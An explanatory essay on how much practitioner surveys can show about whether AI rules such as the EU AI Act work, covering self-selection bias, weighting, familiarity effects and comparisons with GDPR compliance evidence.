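# How much practitioner opinion surveys can tell us about whether AI rules work

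## What it means for a rule to work, and what a practitioner survey asks

A practitioner survey questions people whose job is to apply a rule, such as the compliance officers who check that a company follows the law, its lawyers and auditors, and in small firms often the founder. Governments have started to write rules for artificial intelligence, most prominently the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and practitioner surveys have followed. Lobbyists, journalists and officials cite the results as evidence that a rule succeeds or fails. Whether they are depends on what it means for a rule to work and on what the questionnaire asked.

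Many of the organisations that run these surveys sell services to the people who answer them. Littler (2025), a law firm that describes itself as the world's largest employment practice "representing management", asked more than 400 human resources executives, business leaders and in-house lawyers in Europe about the AI Act. VinciWorks, which published *Only 3.5% of UK compliance professionals say their organisation is ready*, sells online compliance training. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which asked respondents how confident they were about AI and regulatory requirements, sells compliance software. A training company gains when its readers feel unprepared, though a commercial interest like this doesn't make a survey's results false. Professional associations poll their own trades. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), for example, covers people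 who work in IT audit, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields.

Governments also commission surveys. *Measuring Regulatory Performance* (2012), a guide for officials published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, describes many that ministries ordered, often to find out whether a campaign against red tape had succeeded. Business bodies ran others. In May 2009 the Board of Swedish Industry and Commerce for Better Regulation telephoned 600 entrepreneurs and business leaders, with the stated aims of showing what businesses thought and pressing the government to evaluate its own programme.

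Practitioner surveys appeal to policymakers partly because they are quick and cheap. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, questioned AI practitioners about the AI Act through an online form that stayed open for two weeks and took 20 to 30 minutes to fill in. Surveys also reach people such as compliance officers, who see the inside of a firm every working day, while a regulator sees it only during an inspection or after a complaint. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of how companies try to build AI responsibly. Interviews featured in 106 of them and surveys in 28. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Much of what academics and other outsiders know about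 these companies therefore comes from what practitioners have told them.

### From awareness to outcome

Suppose a city requires every employer that screens job applicants with software to pay an independent auditor, once a year, to test that software for bias and to publish the result, much as New York City's hiring law does. For this rule to work, several things have to happen:

1. Employers know that the rule exists and that it covers them.
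2. They comply: they hire the auditor and publish the result.
3. Their conduct changes. An employer whose audit shows that the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men repairs it or stops using it.
4. Harm falls, so that fewer people lose a job to biased software. This is the outcome, the change in the world that the rule is meant to bring about.
5. The cost is acceptable, counting both the auditors' fees and any useful software that employers give up.

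The first four form a chain, and the fifth is a judgement on the whole chain. People who disagree about whether a rule "works" are often looking at different links.

Awareness of a rule, compliance with it and its effect can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 employers use screening software, and at 200 of them it is biased. Of these employers, 800 know about the rule and 400 commission an audit. If biased software is as common among those 400 as elsewhere, and the audits catch every case, 80 employers learn that they have a problem. If half of them fix it, awareness is 80%, compliance is 40%, and the rule has removed 40 of the 200 biased tools, or 20%. Now suppose the employers with biased software tend to avoid the audit, so that only 20 of the 400 audits find bias and 10 employers fix it. Awareness and compliance are unchanged, but the rule has removed only 5%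 of the biased tools.

These links do break in practice. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners have grown steadily more aware of fairness and transparency since 2019, but this awareness did not always change their priorities in daily work. Many interviewees feared that their own procedures were turning into "check-the-box" exercises. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where anti-discrimination law already applies, a few studies found that organisations wrote fairness testing into their formal requirements (step two) but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it (step three), a gap that it took insiders to report.

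*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of the long-running programmes in which lenders check their credit decisions for discrimination, found that vigorous enforcement can lead firms to adopt good practices they might not have chosen themselves, but that success "is not a sure thing". The paper also complains that people who call for evidence-based AI rules mostly want evidence about the risks of AI, and seldom evidence about which kinds of rule reduce them.

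The text of the rule itself comes before the first link. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) built a scoring system for the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. They state that it rates what governments provide on paper and does not estimate enforcement success or outcomes. Practitioner surveys get further along the chain, but how far depends on the question.

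### What the questions touch

Most questions in practitioner surveys fall into five types.

| Type | Typical form | Step it touches | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Do you know the rule and what it requires? | 1 | The respondent's own knowledge |
| Readiness | How prepared is your organisation to comply? | 2, in advance | A forecast |
| Confidence | How sure are you that your AI systems meet the requirements? | 2 | A judgement of one's own employer |
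| Burden | How heavily does the rule weigh on your business? | 5, the cost side | Experience, usually without a measurement |
| Perceived effectiveness | Does the rule protect people? Is it worth the cost? | 4 and 5 | An opinion, mostly about people outside the firm |

No row covers step three, the point at which an employer in the example repairs or drops its software.

Awareness questions are the safest, because respondents are the best authority on what they have heard of, but the wording still matters. In VinciWorks' *Looming Regulations, Limited Knowledge*, 2% of respondents from large companies called themselves "completely aware" of the AI Act. Hardly anyone is completely aware of a long statute, so the figure is weak evidence of how many knew enough to act. The same poll's finding that 29% of UK compliance professionals had not known of the Act before taking the survey is much more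 reliable. Low awareness is a bad sign for a rule, since people seldom follow duties they have never heard of, but high awareness alone does not show that a rule works.

Confidence is harder to interpret. Wolters Kluwer reports that 26.4% of its respondents were confident about their AI projects and regulatory requirements, and another 48% were somewhat confident. The low share of confident respondents could come from firms that are breaking the rules or from careful firms that have looked closely and found how much is unclear. In the hiring example, the employer who has never tested the software may well be the most confident.

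Respondents have first-hand experience of burden, but in Sweden their answers did not match measured costs. The OECD guide compares the areas of law that businesses found most burdensome with the most expensive areas according to the Standard Cost Model, which adds up the time and money firms spend on paperwork. Businesses ranked environmental law first, but it was eighth on the cost list. Company law and accountancy, the two most expensive areas, did not appear on the businesses' list.

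The businesses weren't necessarily wrong, because the cost model covers only administrative work, and a rule can be expensive or maddening without involving any forms. The OECD suggests that both mistaken perceptions and burdens outside the model could explain the gap, but a question about burden can't separate the two. It also doesn't measure benefits, which few of the surveys in the guide asked about. Question order can skew the results as well. In an experiment that the guide describes, people who first rated individual public services reported lower satisfaction with services overall than people who answered the general question first. A business that has just answered a page of questions about costs may judge regulation more harshly on the next page for the same reason.

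Survey questions about perceived effectiveness come closest to asking whether a rule works, but they are also the ones practitioners have the least evidence to answer. A compliance officer in the hiring example sees the audit report. To know whether harm had fallen, the officer would have to know how employers across the city treated applicants before and after the rule, and no job inside one firm provides that information.

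Few questions of any type ask about something the respondent has seen happen. Lai and colleagues' questionnaire is more careful than most, but it still asks mainly about self-assessed knowledge, perceived importance, expected effort and perceived risk. It also asks whether policies and responsible staff exist, and its question on recent audit findings is about the closest it gets to asking about an event. Only 15 people completed it, and the researchers rightly present the results as exploratory. In ISACA's poll, 90% of respondents said they "believe" employees in their organisation use AI, which is probably true, but checking a firm's software logs would settle the matter.

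Littler (2026) shows the value of asking employers about facts that an HR director can check. In this survey, 68% of employers said they had a formal policy on AI use at work, and 55% said they had a formal process for reviewing or approving AI tools. These answers imply that at least 13% had a policy but no review process, the kind of paper compliance that outsiders struggle to detect. The trend is less certain. A year earlier, 38% reported a specific policy and another 13% reported guidelines, so the rise is 30 points or 17, depending on whether the firms with guidelines counted them as a formal policy in the later survey.

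A survey could easily ask about step three with a question such as "In the past twelve months, did an audit lead your organisation to change or stop using a hiring tool?" Respondents would be reporting an event, though they could still lie or forget.

### Why answers about the AI Act are mostly expectations

Questions about events need a rule that already applies, and the best-known part of the AI Act does not apply yet. The Act sorts AI systems into four classes, which the European Commission labels unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or no risk. It bans the first class, which includes social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet strict requirements before selling them, including risk assessment, good-quality data, activity logs, documentation and human oversight. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, so the hiring tools in the running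 example are high-risk. Transparency duties cover systems such as chatbots, whose users should know that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI now in use in the EU, such as spam filters, falls into the last class, for which the Act adds no rules.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025, along with a duty on companies to see that their staff understand AI. Rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, as business groups had lobbied for. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and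 national authorities were not ready.

Practitioners' statements about the high-risk duties so far are therefore expectations. In Littler's 2025 survey, 18% of respondents said they were very prepared to comply with the AI Act and 20% said they were not at all prepared. The hiring provisions were then less than a year away, and they have since been delayed by sixteen months. Respondents were also judging themselves against unfinished standards. Since the bans and the staff-training duty already applied, a question about "the AI Act" covered both duties in force and duties still to come, and each respondent could weigh the two differently.

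Expectations still matter, because firms act on them. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners cite coming laws, including the AI Act, when they ask their managers for money and staff. A rule can change behavior before it binds anyone, and researchers could detect this in a survey by asking what the firm had already done.

### Three other kinds of evidence

Incident data are collected reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, and they bear on step four. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), for example, compares 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 with provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. Such data include only what someone noticed and reported, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns that software made the decision.

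An enforcement record consists of a regulator's complaints, inspections, orders and fines. It shows breaches of step two that an official has established. A short record can mean either that firms obey or that nobody is checking.

A quasi-experiment estimates a rule's effect without random assignment, by comparing groups that came under the rule with similar groups that did not. The most common version is difference-in-differences. If the gap between men's and women's interview rates falls from 10 points to 6 in a city with an audit rule, and from 10 to 8 in a similar city without one, the estimated effect is 4 minus 2, or 2 points. The method assumes that the gap would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the rule, and it needs data from before and after the rule took effect.

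The AI Act's high-risk duties can have no enforcement record or before-and-after comparison of this kind until they apply. Incident data exist, but for now they can show only the harm the duties are supposed to reduce. Of the four instruments, only a survey can be used to question the people a rule will bind before it applies to them, which partly explains why surveys have been so prominent in the argument over the Act.

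## Polls of compliance professionals on AI rules

Most polls of compliance professionals cover only readiness, not whether the rules work. The *Global AI Regulation Report*, published in June 2024 by Berkeley Research Group (BRG), is an exception. BRG, a consulting firm whose services include compliance advice, surveyed 214 people in March and April 2024, a third each from North America, Asia–Pacific, and the Europe, Middle East and Africa region. According to Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, 43% were top executives, 33% were senior executives or directors, 13% were in-house lawyers and 11% were outside lawyers. These executives (about 163) and lawyers (about 51) are more likely to supervise compliance work or advise on it than to do it.

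About a third of them called current AI policy "very effective", about a third "moderately effective", and the rest "slightly effective" or "not effective". It is hard to know what they were rating. The EU had only just approved the AI Act, and none of its duties applied yet. The United States had a presidential order and various state laws, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had a business-friendly guide. A respondent in Singapore and one in Chicago were therefore rating different rules on the same scale. BRG also did not say what the rules should be effective at, so one person could have been thinking about preventing discrimination and another about legal certainty.

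Among lawyers, 22% said current policy was "not effective", compared with 10% of executives. That is about 11 lawyers and 16 executives.

Some of the results changed as people passed them on. BRG titled its press release *Just 36% of Corporate Leaders Believe AI Policy Will Provide Necessary Guardrails* (2024), but 36% is the share who felt *strongly* that future policy would do so. Among respondents from technology companies, 94% agreed that it would, so many of the remaining 64% probably agreed less strongly. BRG also reported that four in ten respondents were "highly confident" of complying with current rules. Legal Dive attributed that figure to lawyers alone, and *Counsel Grapple with Global AI Regulation Challenges*, on the website Legal.io, described the results as "a pervasive lack of confidence". BRG had some interest in gloomy readings, since it sells help to worried companies.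 Amy Worley, a managing director at BRG, said in the press release that "where there is uncertainty there is also value". BRG called the report "inaugural" but seems not to have published a second edition.

### Confidence in the AI Act, and in AI rules generally

Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger poll in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and related fields, ran the poll in spring 2024 and published the analysis with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. The 671 respondents came from 45 countries and territories, but 65% worked for organisations with headquarters in North America and 24% for European ones.

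Sentinella and colleagues give the question as "Are you confident in your compliance with the EU AI Act?", while they label the chart of answers as confidence in the organisation's *ability* to be compliant. Only the second version makes much sense for spring 2024. The results were:

- 52% were "somewhat" or "totally" confident.
- 14% were "not at all confident".
- 23% said their organisation was not in scope.
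- 12% did not know or had no opinion.

These figures already add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding, so the scale can't have included "not very confident". It offered two degrees of confidence but only one of doubt, so someone with mild doubts had to pick "somewhat confident", "not at all confident" or no opinion. This probably raised the 52%. But the 52% is a share of all respondents, including those who thought the Act did not cover them. Among the rest, 52 of every 77, or 68%, were confident.

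*Most firms unprepared for AI rules as GDPR pressure grows* (IT Brief UK, 6 March 2026) reports a poll of 230 compliance, legal and IT professionals by VinciWorks, a British training company. VinciWorks led with the finding that 3.5% of respondents, or eight people, considered their organisation fully prepared for changing AI rules. Another 29% were still working out which rules applied to them, 28% knew the rules but had no clear plan, and 6% were unsure where they stood. VinciWorks adds up these last three groups to say that 63% could not describe their organisation as prepared. Only 3.5% of the remaining 37% are accounted for, so about a third of all respondents must have given some answer in between, such as partly prepared, that the press release leaves out.

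The company sells training, and it called its result about training the "most significant finding". Only 22% of respondents said their organisation gave AI training that they considered effective, and 48% had no training but wanted it. The company's commercial interest shows in what it asked about and which result it put first. None of the published questions was about whether any rule reduces harm.

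*Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* (Global Legal Post, 2026) reported a fourth poll, by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which 78% of executives lacked "strong confidence" that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton grouped moderately confident respondents with the pessimists, whereas Sentinella and colleagues grouped them with the optimists.

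| Poll | Respondents | Confidence in complying |
|---|---|---|
| BRG, March–April 2024 | 214 executives and lawyers in three world regions | 40% "highly confident" |
| Sentinella and colleagues, spring 2024 | 671 people, mostly at North American organisations | 52% "somewhat" or "totally" confident |
| VinciWorks, early 2026 | 230 compliance, legal and IT professionals | 9% "very confident", 30% "somewhat" |
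| Global Legal Post, on Grant Thornton's 2026 poll | US business executives | 22% strongly confident of passing an audit |

The share choosing the most confident answer ranges from 9% to 40% across the polls. Chance would explain only a few percentage points of that spread. The rest must come from differences in the questions, the rules, the dates and the people who answered, and nobody can say how much each contributed. People can therefore cite one poll to argue that companies are ready for AI rules and another to argue that they are not.

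### Who answers

BRG and VinciWorks did not explain in their announcements how they found their respondents. For a newer poll, Transcend, a company that sells privacy compliance software, questioned people who stopped at its booth at a privacy conference. Transcend's *We asked privacy leaders about AI at the IAPP Global Summit* (2026) reported that 70% of them had made at least some progress with AI, with uses already in production. Companies with no AI to govern have less reason to send someone to that conference, and the people they do send have less reason to stop at that booth.

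This is self-selection bias, the error that arises when willingness to answer is linked to the answer given. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how large it is. For any survey, however the pollster found the respondents,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the survey's average minus the true average for the whole population. The share of the population that answered is f. The standard deviation of opinion in the population is σ, which is 0.5 for a yes/no question on which people split evenly. The correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and holding a particular view is ρ (rho). Meng calls it the data defect correlation, and it is zero when people's decision to answer is unrelated to their views.

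The formula comes from scoring everyone in the population 1 if they answered the survey and 0 if they did not. The survey's error equals the covariance between that score and people's views, divided by f, the share who answered. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The formula is exact and needs no assumption about how people came to take part, but it holds only if they answer truthfully. Exaggerated answers add a separate error.

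Suppose 500 of 50,000 compliance professionals answer the question "Are the AI rules working?", and the profession as a whole is evenly split. The fraction who respond, f, is 0.01, so the middle term, √((1 − f)/f), is √99, or 9.95. The standard deviation for an even split is 0.5. If the correlation between responding and thinking the rules work is 0.02, the error is 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.10. The survey will show about 60% saying yes when the true figure is 50%.

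A correlation of 0.02 between thinking the rules work and answering the poll corresponds to quite a lot of self-selection. Of the 25,000 people who think the rules work, 300 answer, and of the 25,000 who think they don't, 200 answer, so supporters are one and a half times as likely to reply. This could easily happen if the invitation comes from an association whose members have built careers on the rules, and the opposite could just as easily happen if a lobby group sends it. When 1% of people answer and opinion is evenly split, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.10, so 0.02 is a fifth of the maximum.

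Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally large error on average. It is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ squared. Here that is 1/99 × 2,500, or about 25, so the 500 answers are about as accurate as 25 random ones.

Collecting more answers may not help, a problem Meng summarizes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the pollster gets 5,000 replies and supporters are still one and a half times as likely to reply, the result is still 60%, but the margin of error a pollster would normally report shrinks from about 4.4 points to 1.4. The true figure of 50% lies outside both margins, and the larger poll makes the wrong result look far more certain.

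A poll's error also depends on what share of the population responded, and the populations in these polls are large and vaguely defined. Nobody knows how many corporate leaders and senior lawyers BRG's 214 respondents represented. If there were a million, a correlation of only 0.002 between responding and holding a given opinion would move an evenly split result by about 7 points.

A pollster can't calculate the correlation from the answers alone, because the data include only people who answered. The calculation also needs the true figure from an outside source, such as an election result. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* relied on official vaccination counts from the pandemic. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, compared a 60,000-person survey with the results of the 2024 US presidential election. The 4,222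 respondents in Texas estimated Donald Trump's vote share only as accurately as a random sample of 19 people would, and the 88 in Wyoming only as accurately as a random sample of 17. These figures include respondents who did not vote, which makes the survey look worse than it was. Among confirmed voters, the correlation was about a third smaller.

Some answers in practitioner surveys can be checked against outside evidence. For example, a regulator could inspect a random sample of firms and compare its findings with what firms told a pollster. The error in a poll on whether the AI Act works can't be measured, because there is no count of how many professionals really believe that it does.

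### What weighting repairs

Pollsters usually weight lopsided samples, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics such as region or company size. This works when those characteristics explain who answered.

Suppose half of the 50,000 professionals work at large firms, where 70% think the rules work, and half at small firms, where 30% do. The true figure is again 50%. Large firms have more staff with time for questionnaires, so 400 of the 500 answers come from them, and the raw result is 62%. If the pollster counts each answer from a large firm as 0.625 and each answer from a small firm as 2.5, the two groups have equal weight and the result is 50%.

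Now suppose that, within both kinds of firm, people who think the rules work are also one and a half times as likely to answer as those who don't. The raw result rises to 70%. Weighting by firm size lowers it to 58%, which is still 8 points too high, because this weighting can't remove a bias among people at firms of the same size. The pollster couldn't detect this error from the data.

Chooi's election survey had this problem on a large scale. Although its organisers matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, it had too few Trump voters. The bias disappeared only after they weighted on the actual election result, when the poll was no longer needed as a forecast. Chooi made a more useful correction by taking the correlation from the 2016 edition of the same survey, assuming it would be similar in 2024, and subtracting the implied error. This reduced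 typical errors in Trump's share of the vote by state from 13 points to 5, but it required data from a past election.

Polls of compliance professionals are harder to correct by ordinary weighting than election polls, because weighting requires population totals and there is no census of people who work on AI compliance. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) review the available methods in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* and note that researchers can correct little when they have only the sample. So the IAPP could not know whether 65% was too high a share of North American employers for its profession or about right.

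Weighting can also make results less stable. When 100 people from small firms represent half the profession, a few odd answers among them move the total. Some pollsters allow for this by reporting an "effective sample size", usually based on a measure the statistician Leslie Kish devised in 1965. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's measure covers only the extra noise from uneven weights and leaves out any remaining selection bias. An "effective sample size: 400" under an opt-in poll is therefore usually not Meng's number.

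The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, concluded that "claims of representativeness should be avoided" for opt-in panels, as Arletti and colleagues recount. Arletti and colleagues do not oppose such samples, for practical reasons. One study they cite put the cost of an online interview at $10 and of a face-to-face interview at $192. Random samples have also become less random because people refuse to take part. Response rates in the European Social Survey, a large academic survey, fell from 60% in 2004 to 40% in 2024. A random sample of compliance officers would have refusals too, but its advantage over an opt-in panel is that the researcher has a list of the people who did not reply and can follow up with some of them to see whether their answers differ.

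### Familiarity

A poll that asks compliance professionals to compare AI rules could mislead if they know some rules better than others, even if it reached every professional in the country. Respondents may name a rule, or rate it higher, because they know it or work with it, a tendency called familiarity bias.

A poll can favor one AI law over another just because more respondents have heard of it. Suppose laws A and B are equally good, and of 100 professionals, 60 know only A, 10 know only B and 30 know both. When a pollster asks which law is better, the 60 name A and the 10 name B, because each group knows only one law. The 30 who know both have no reason to prefer either and split evenly, so A wins 75 to 25.

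Nobody in this example judged badly, and the pollster can fix the problem by reporting only the answers of the 30 people who know both laws. That cuts the sample by 70% but gives the right answer, an even split. A "don't know" option is a weaker fix, because many people who know only one law will still feel able to answer.

People who like a rule *because* they know it are harder to deal with. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and they have run hundreds of experiments on it since Robert Zajonc's work in 1968. In these experiments, people usually grow fonder of things just by encountering them. Serenko and Bontis (2011), in *What's familiar is excellent*, looked for the effect in the survey answers of 233 knowledge management researchers, who had scored 20 academic journals on how much each contributed to theory and practice and had also said how well they knew each one. The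 original survey had gone out in 20 versions with the journals in random order, so that no journal gained from its position on the list.

The average correlation between knowing a journal and rating it highly was 0.87. Researchers who had published in a journal rated it 5.27 out of 7, compared with 2.19 from those who hadn't. Reviewers and editors favoured their journals by a similar margin. Serenko and Bontis took this as a sign that exposure, not vanity, raised the ratings, since reviewing for a journal brings less prestige than publishing in it.

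These numbers don't prove that familiarity caused the high ratings. Researchers read good journals more and send their best work to them, so a journal's quality could explain both its familiarity and its score. The familiarity scale also included "never heard of it", so some of the very low scores may have come from people who knew nothing about the journal, as in the example of the two laws. Serenko and Bontis recommended using such rankings alongside other evidence, including citation counts.

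Knowing a rule well doesn't always make people rate it more highly, either. The lawyers in BRG's poll presumably knew AI law better than the executives did, and they thought less of it. People who work with a rule every day also see where it fails. Familiarity more dependably affects what people mention. For IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 people in privacy, AI governance and related fields each chose the three most important risks to the governance of digital technologies from a list of 22. If they had chosen at random, about 14% would have picked each risk. The most popular choice, at 24%, was that politicians were giving governance and compliance a lower priority. The respondents may be right, and they would be among the first to notice, but this risk also bears most directly on their own jobs.

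### The privacy teams' confidence

In the IAPP's 2024 poll, 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the AI Act where the privacy function led on AI governance, compared with 52% overall and 36% where the IT department led. Familiarity might explain this result, but *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* concludes that privacy teams are better candidates for the job and IT departments poor ones.

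Privacy staff have worked with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, since 2018, and much of the AI Act looks familiar to them, including its risk assessments, documentation and fines. That familiarity may make them feel surer that they comply, even if they have done no more to comply. The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, so many of its respondents probably work in privacy. Those respondents were judging their own team in organisations where privacy leads, and a different department where IT leads. Surveys in which data protection officers rate their own role have the same problem.

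The rival explanation is that the privacy teams really are better prepared, and the report's case studies lend it some support. Mastercard's AI governance programme grew out of its privacy and data teams' work on the GDPR, and IBM's privacy office adapted its privacy assessment system to cover AI. An organisation that already has a procedure for assessing risky uses of personal data can add questions about AI to it instead of creating a new one.

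Organisation size and respondents' views on whether the Act applied to them also complicate the comparison. Ethics and compliance teams were even more confident than privacy teams, at 74%, but they work at much larger organisations, with an average of 43,460 employees against 24,565 for the whole sample. Confidence rises with size in this poll, so the budget may matter more than the department. Some of the gaps also come from respondents who said the Act did not apply to them. Where a senior vice president was the most senior person in AI governance, 71% were confident, 19 points above the overall figure. But only 12% of that group said the Act did not apply to them, compared with 23% overall. Excluding those respondents from both groups shrinks the gap to about 13 points.

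The poll measured only confidence, so it can't show which explanation is right. A researcher could find out by asking each organisation whether it keeps a list of its AI systems, then checking a random sample of the answers. If privacy-led organisations had lists more often, their confidence would be justified.

Respondents in audit and internal control were the least confident group, with 38% "not at all confident", compared with 14% overall. The report treats this as a reason not to put auditors in charge, but auditors' job is to look for failures, so their doubts may be the best evidence in the poll.

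### Trends and gaps

The best defence of these polls is that a biased measure can still show change, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy will still show whether someone is losing weight.

The arithmetic mostly supports this. In the earlier example, supporters of the rules were one and a half times as likely to answer, so a true figure of 50% came out as 60%. Suppose that a year later true support has risen to 60% and supporters are still one and a half times as likely to answer. The poll will report 69%. Both results are about 10 points too high, but the reported rise of 9 points is close to the real one. If instead opinion stays the same but opponents become as likely to answer as supporters, the poll drops from 60% to 50%, which would look like a sharp loss of confidence in the rules.

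A trend can be informative if the same kinds of people answer each time. ISACA surveys privacy professionals in its own community every year. In the latest survey, of more than 1,800 people, 71% named the rapid evolution of technology as a source of stress, up from 63% a year before. That community probably differs from the profession at large, but it probably hasn't changed much in a year, so the rise is more believable than either percentage.

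An Irish poll gives reason for more caution. The Irish Examiner's *Most financial compliance professionals still unaware of EU rules governing AI* (2025) reported that 23% of compliance professionals, most of them in financial services, were familiar with the EU's AI legislation, up from 7% in 2024. The rise makes sense, since the Act came into force between the two polls. But the share of firms using or testing AI fell from 37% to 26%, while businesses generally were adopting it. The pollster more likely reached a different mix of firms in the second year than found a real decline. If so, the growth in familiarity could be larger than it looks, because people at firms without AI have less reason to study AI law. Polling the same people both times would have avoided this uncertainty.

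The IAPP's annual governance survey could show how confidence in the AI Act has changed since 2024. The *Navigate* results from the 2026 survey are about risks and don't include a question on confidence in the Act.

Gaps between groups in a single poll can also be informative if the groups selected themselves in much the same way. BRG's poll found a 12-point gap between 51 lawyers and 163 executives. Even if both groups had been random samples, chance could just about produce a gap that size. North Americans were also more sceptical than other respondents, with 18% calling current policy "not effective" compared with 9% in Asia–Pacific. If many of the lawyers were North American, part of the gap between the professions is a gap between regions.

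When BRG asked what future policy should look like, the lawyers cared most about whether regulators could enforce it, while the executives wanted it to be flexible and transparent. A lawyer who calls a rule ineffective may mean that nobody enforces it, and a regulator's record of inspections and fines can show whether that is true.

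## Data protection officers on whether companies obey the GDPR

Regulators have hardly begun to enforce laws written for AI, so there is little evidence against which to check practitioners' opinions of them. The GDPR makes a better test because it has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over the data that organisations hold about them, requires organisations to explain how they use that data, and lets national regulators impose large fines. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer (DPO) to monitor compliance from the inside. Campaigners and regulators have surveyed these officers, and their answers can be compared with eight years of complaints and fines.

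Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed 125 empirical studies of EU data protection law and found that most relied on self-reported or publicly available data. They also complained that people call the GDPR a success or a failure without stating their criteria, and often rely on the number of cases and the size of the fines. It is easier to assess one duty at a time, because one can check, for example, whether a company answered a letter.

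### What DPOs told noyb

noyb is an Austrian campaign group, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, that brings GDPR complaints against companies. In November 2023 it used its own newsletter and social media to recruit data protection professionals for a survey of 65 questions. It received 2,173 responses and kept 1,048. According to noyb's *DPO survey* (2024), most respondents thought the GDPR had "significantly improved" how companies handle personal data. But 74.4% agreed that an inspector who walked into an average company would find "relevant violations".

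People who read a litigation group's newsletter probably worry more about violations than the average DPO does. Among noyb's respondents, those who expected violations outnumbered the rest by 2.9 to 1. If the whole profession were evenly split, people who expected violations would have to be 2.9 times as likely to answer to produce that ratio. If they were only 1.5 times as likely, about 66% of all DPOs would expect violations. So self-selection would have to be strong for there to be no real majority, which is possible with this newsletter.

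The 74.4% is also a share of respondents, not of companies. If every DPO in Europe knew that exactly 60% of companies had relevant violations, all of them would agree that an inspector would find some at an average company, and the survey would show 100%. If they all knew the share was 40%, the survey would show zero. We can tell from the answers that most respondents think more than half of companies have relevant violations, but not how far above half they put the share.

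A DPO who reports violations at their own company is admitting that part of the job has gone badly, and might fear that the employer will find out. Asking about "an average company" removes these concerns, and respondents may still draw on what they have seen at their own. But most DPOs know only one company well, and perhaps a few more from earlier jobs or clients. They learn about other companies from colleagues, conferences and news about fines, which feature companies that got into trouble. The answers don't show how much respondents saw first-hand and how much they heard from others. noyb could have asked how many organisations each respondent had worked for in the past five years, and at how many of them the respondent had seen a violation.

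"Relevant violations" is also a low bar, because the GDPR contains many duties. If a company has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 duties, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of meeting all of them. Inspectors would find a violation at nearly two thirds of such companies, even though each meets almost all of its duties. This explains how the same respondents could be fairly positive about particular duties. Among them, 57.8% thought most companies met their core duties to inform people, and 58.9% thought most respected people's core rights over their data.

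Inspections and research suggest that the 74.4% were right about the average company. *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (CNIL, 2023) reports that France's regulator, the CNIL, made 125 online checks of how websites use cookies, the small files that let advertisers track people from site to site. These led to 94 orders to comply, or about three for every four checks. The CNIL concentrated on popular sites and may have picked likely offenders. But *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) cites a large automated study that found at least one GDPR violation on 72.2% of websites. Both figures cover little more than cookies and consent, so a full inspection would presumably find more violations.

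Schrems said that such survey results would be "unimaginable" for tax law or fire safety. He may be right, but noyb offered no survey of tax advisers or fire inspectors for comparison, and an inspector who checked every fire door in an average office building might well find a violation.

### Information duties and access requests

The GDPR sets out what a company must tell people about its use of their data, and it also requires "clear and plain language". German firms did better on the first part. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, found that firms disclosed more after the GDPR took effect, but that their privacy policies did not become more readable. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, describe the data, 585,329 snapshots of the policies of 75,683 firms between 2014 and 2021. They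 scored each text with a German version of a standard readability formula:

score = 180 − (average words per sentence) − 58.5 × (average syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores 43, and anything under 50 counts as difficult. On average, policies became slightly harder to read after the GDPR. The formula doesn't measure whether a text makes sense, but some American states apply this kind of test to insurance contracts.

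So the 57.8% may be right that most companies publish the required information, even if customers can't follow it. DPOs are badly placed to judge whether customers understand the policies, because they often write or approve them and already know what the sentences mean.

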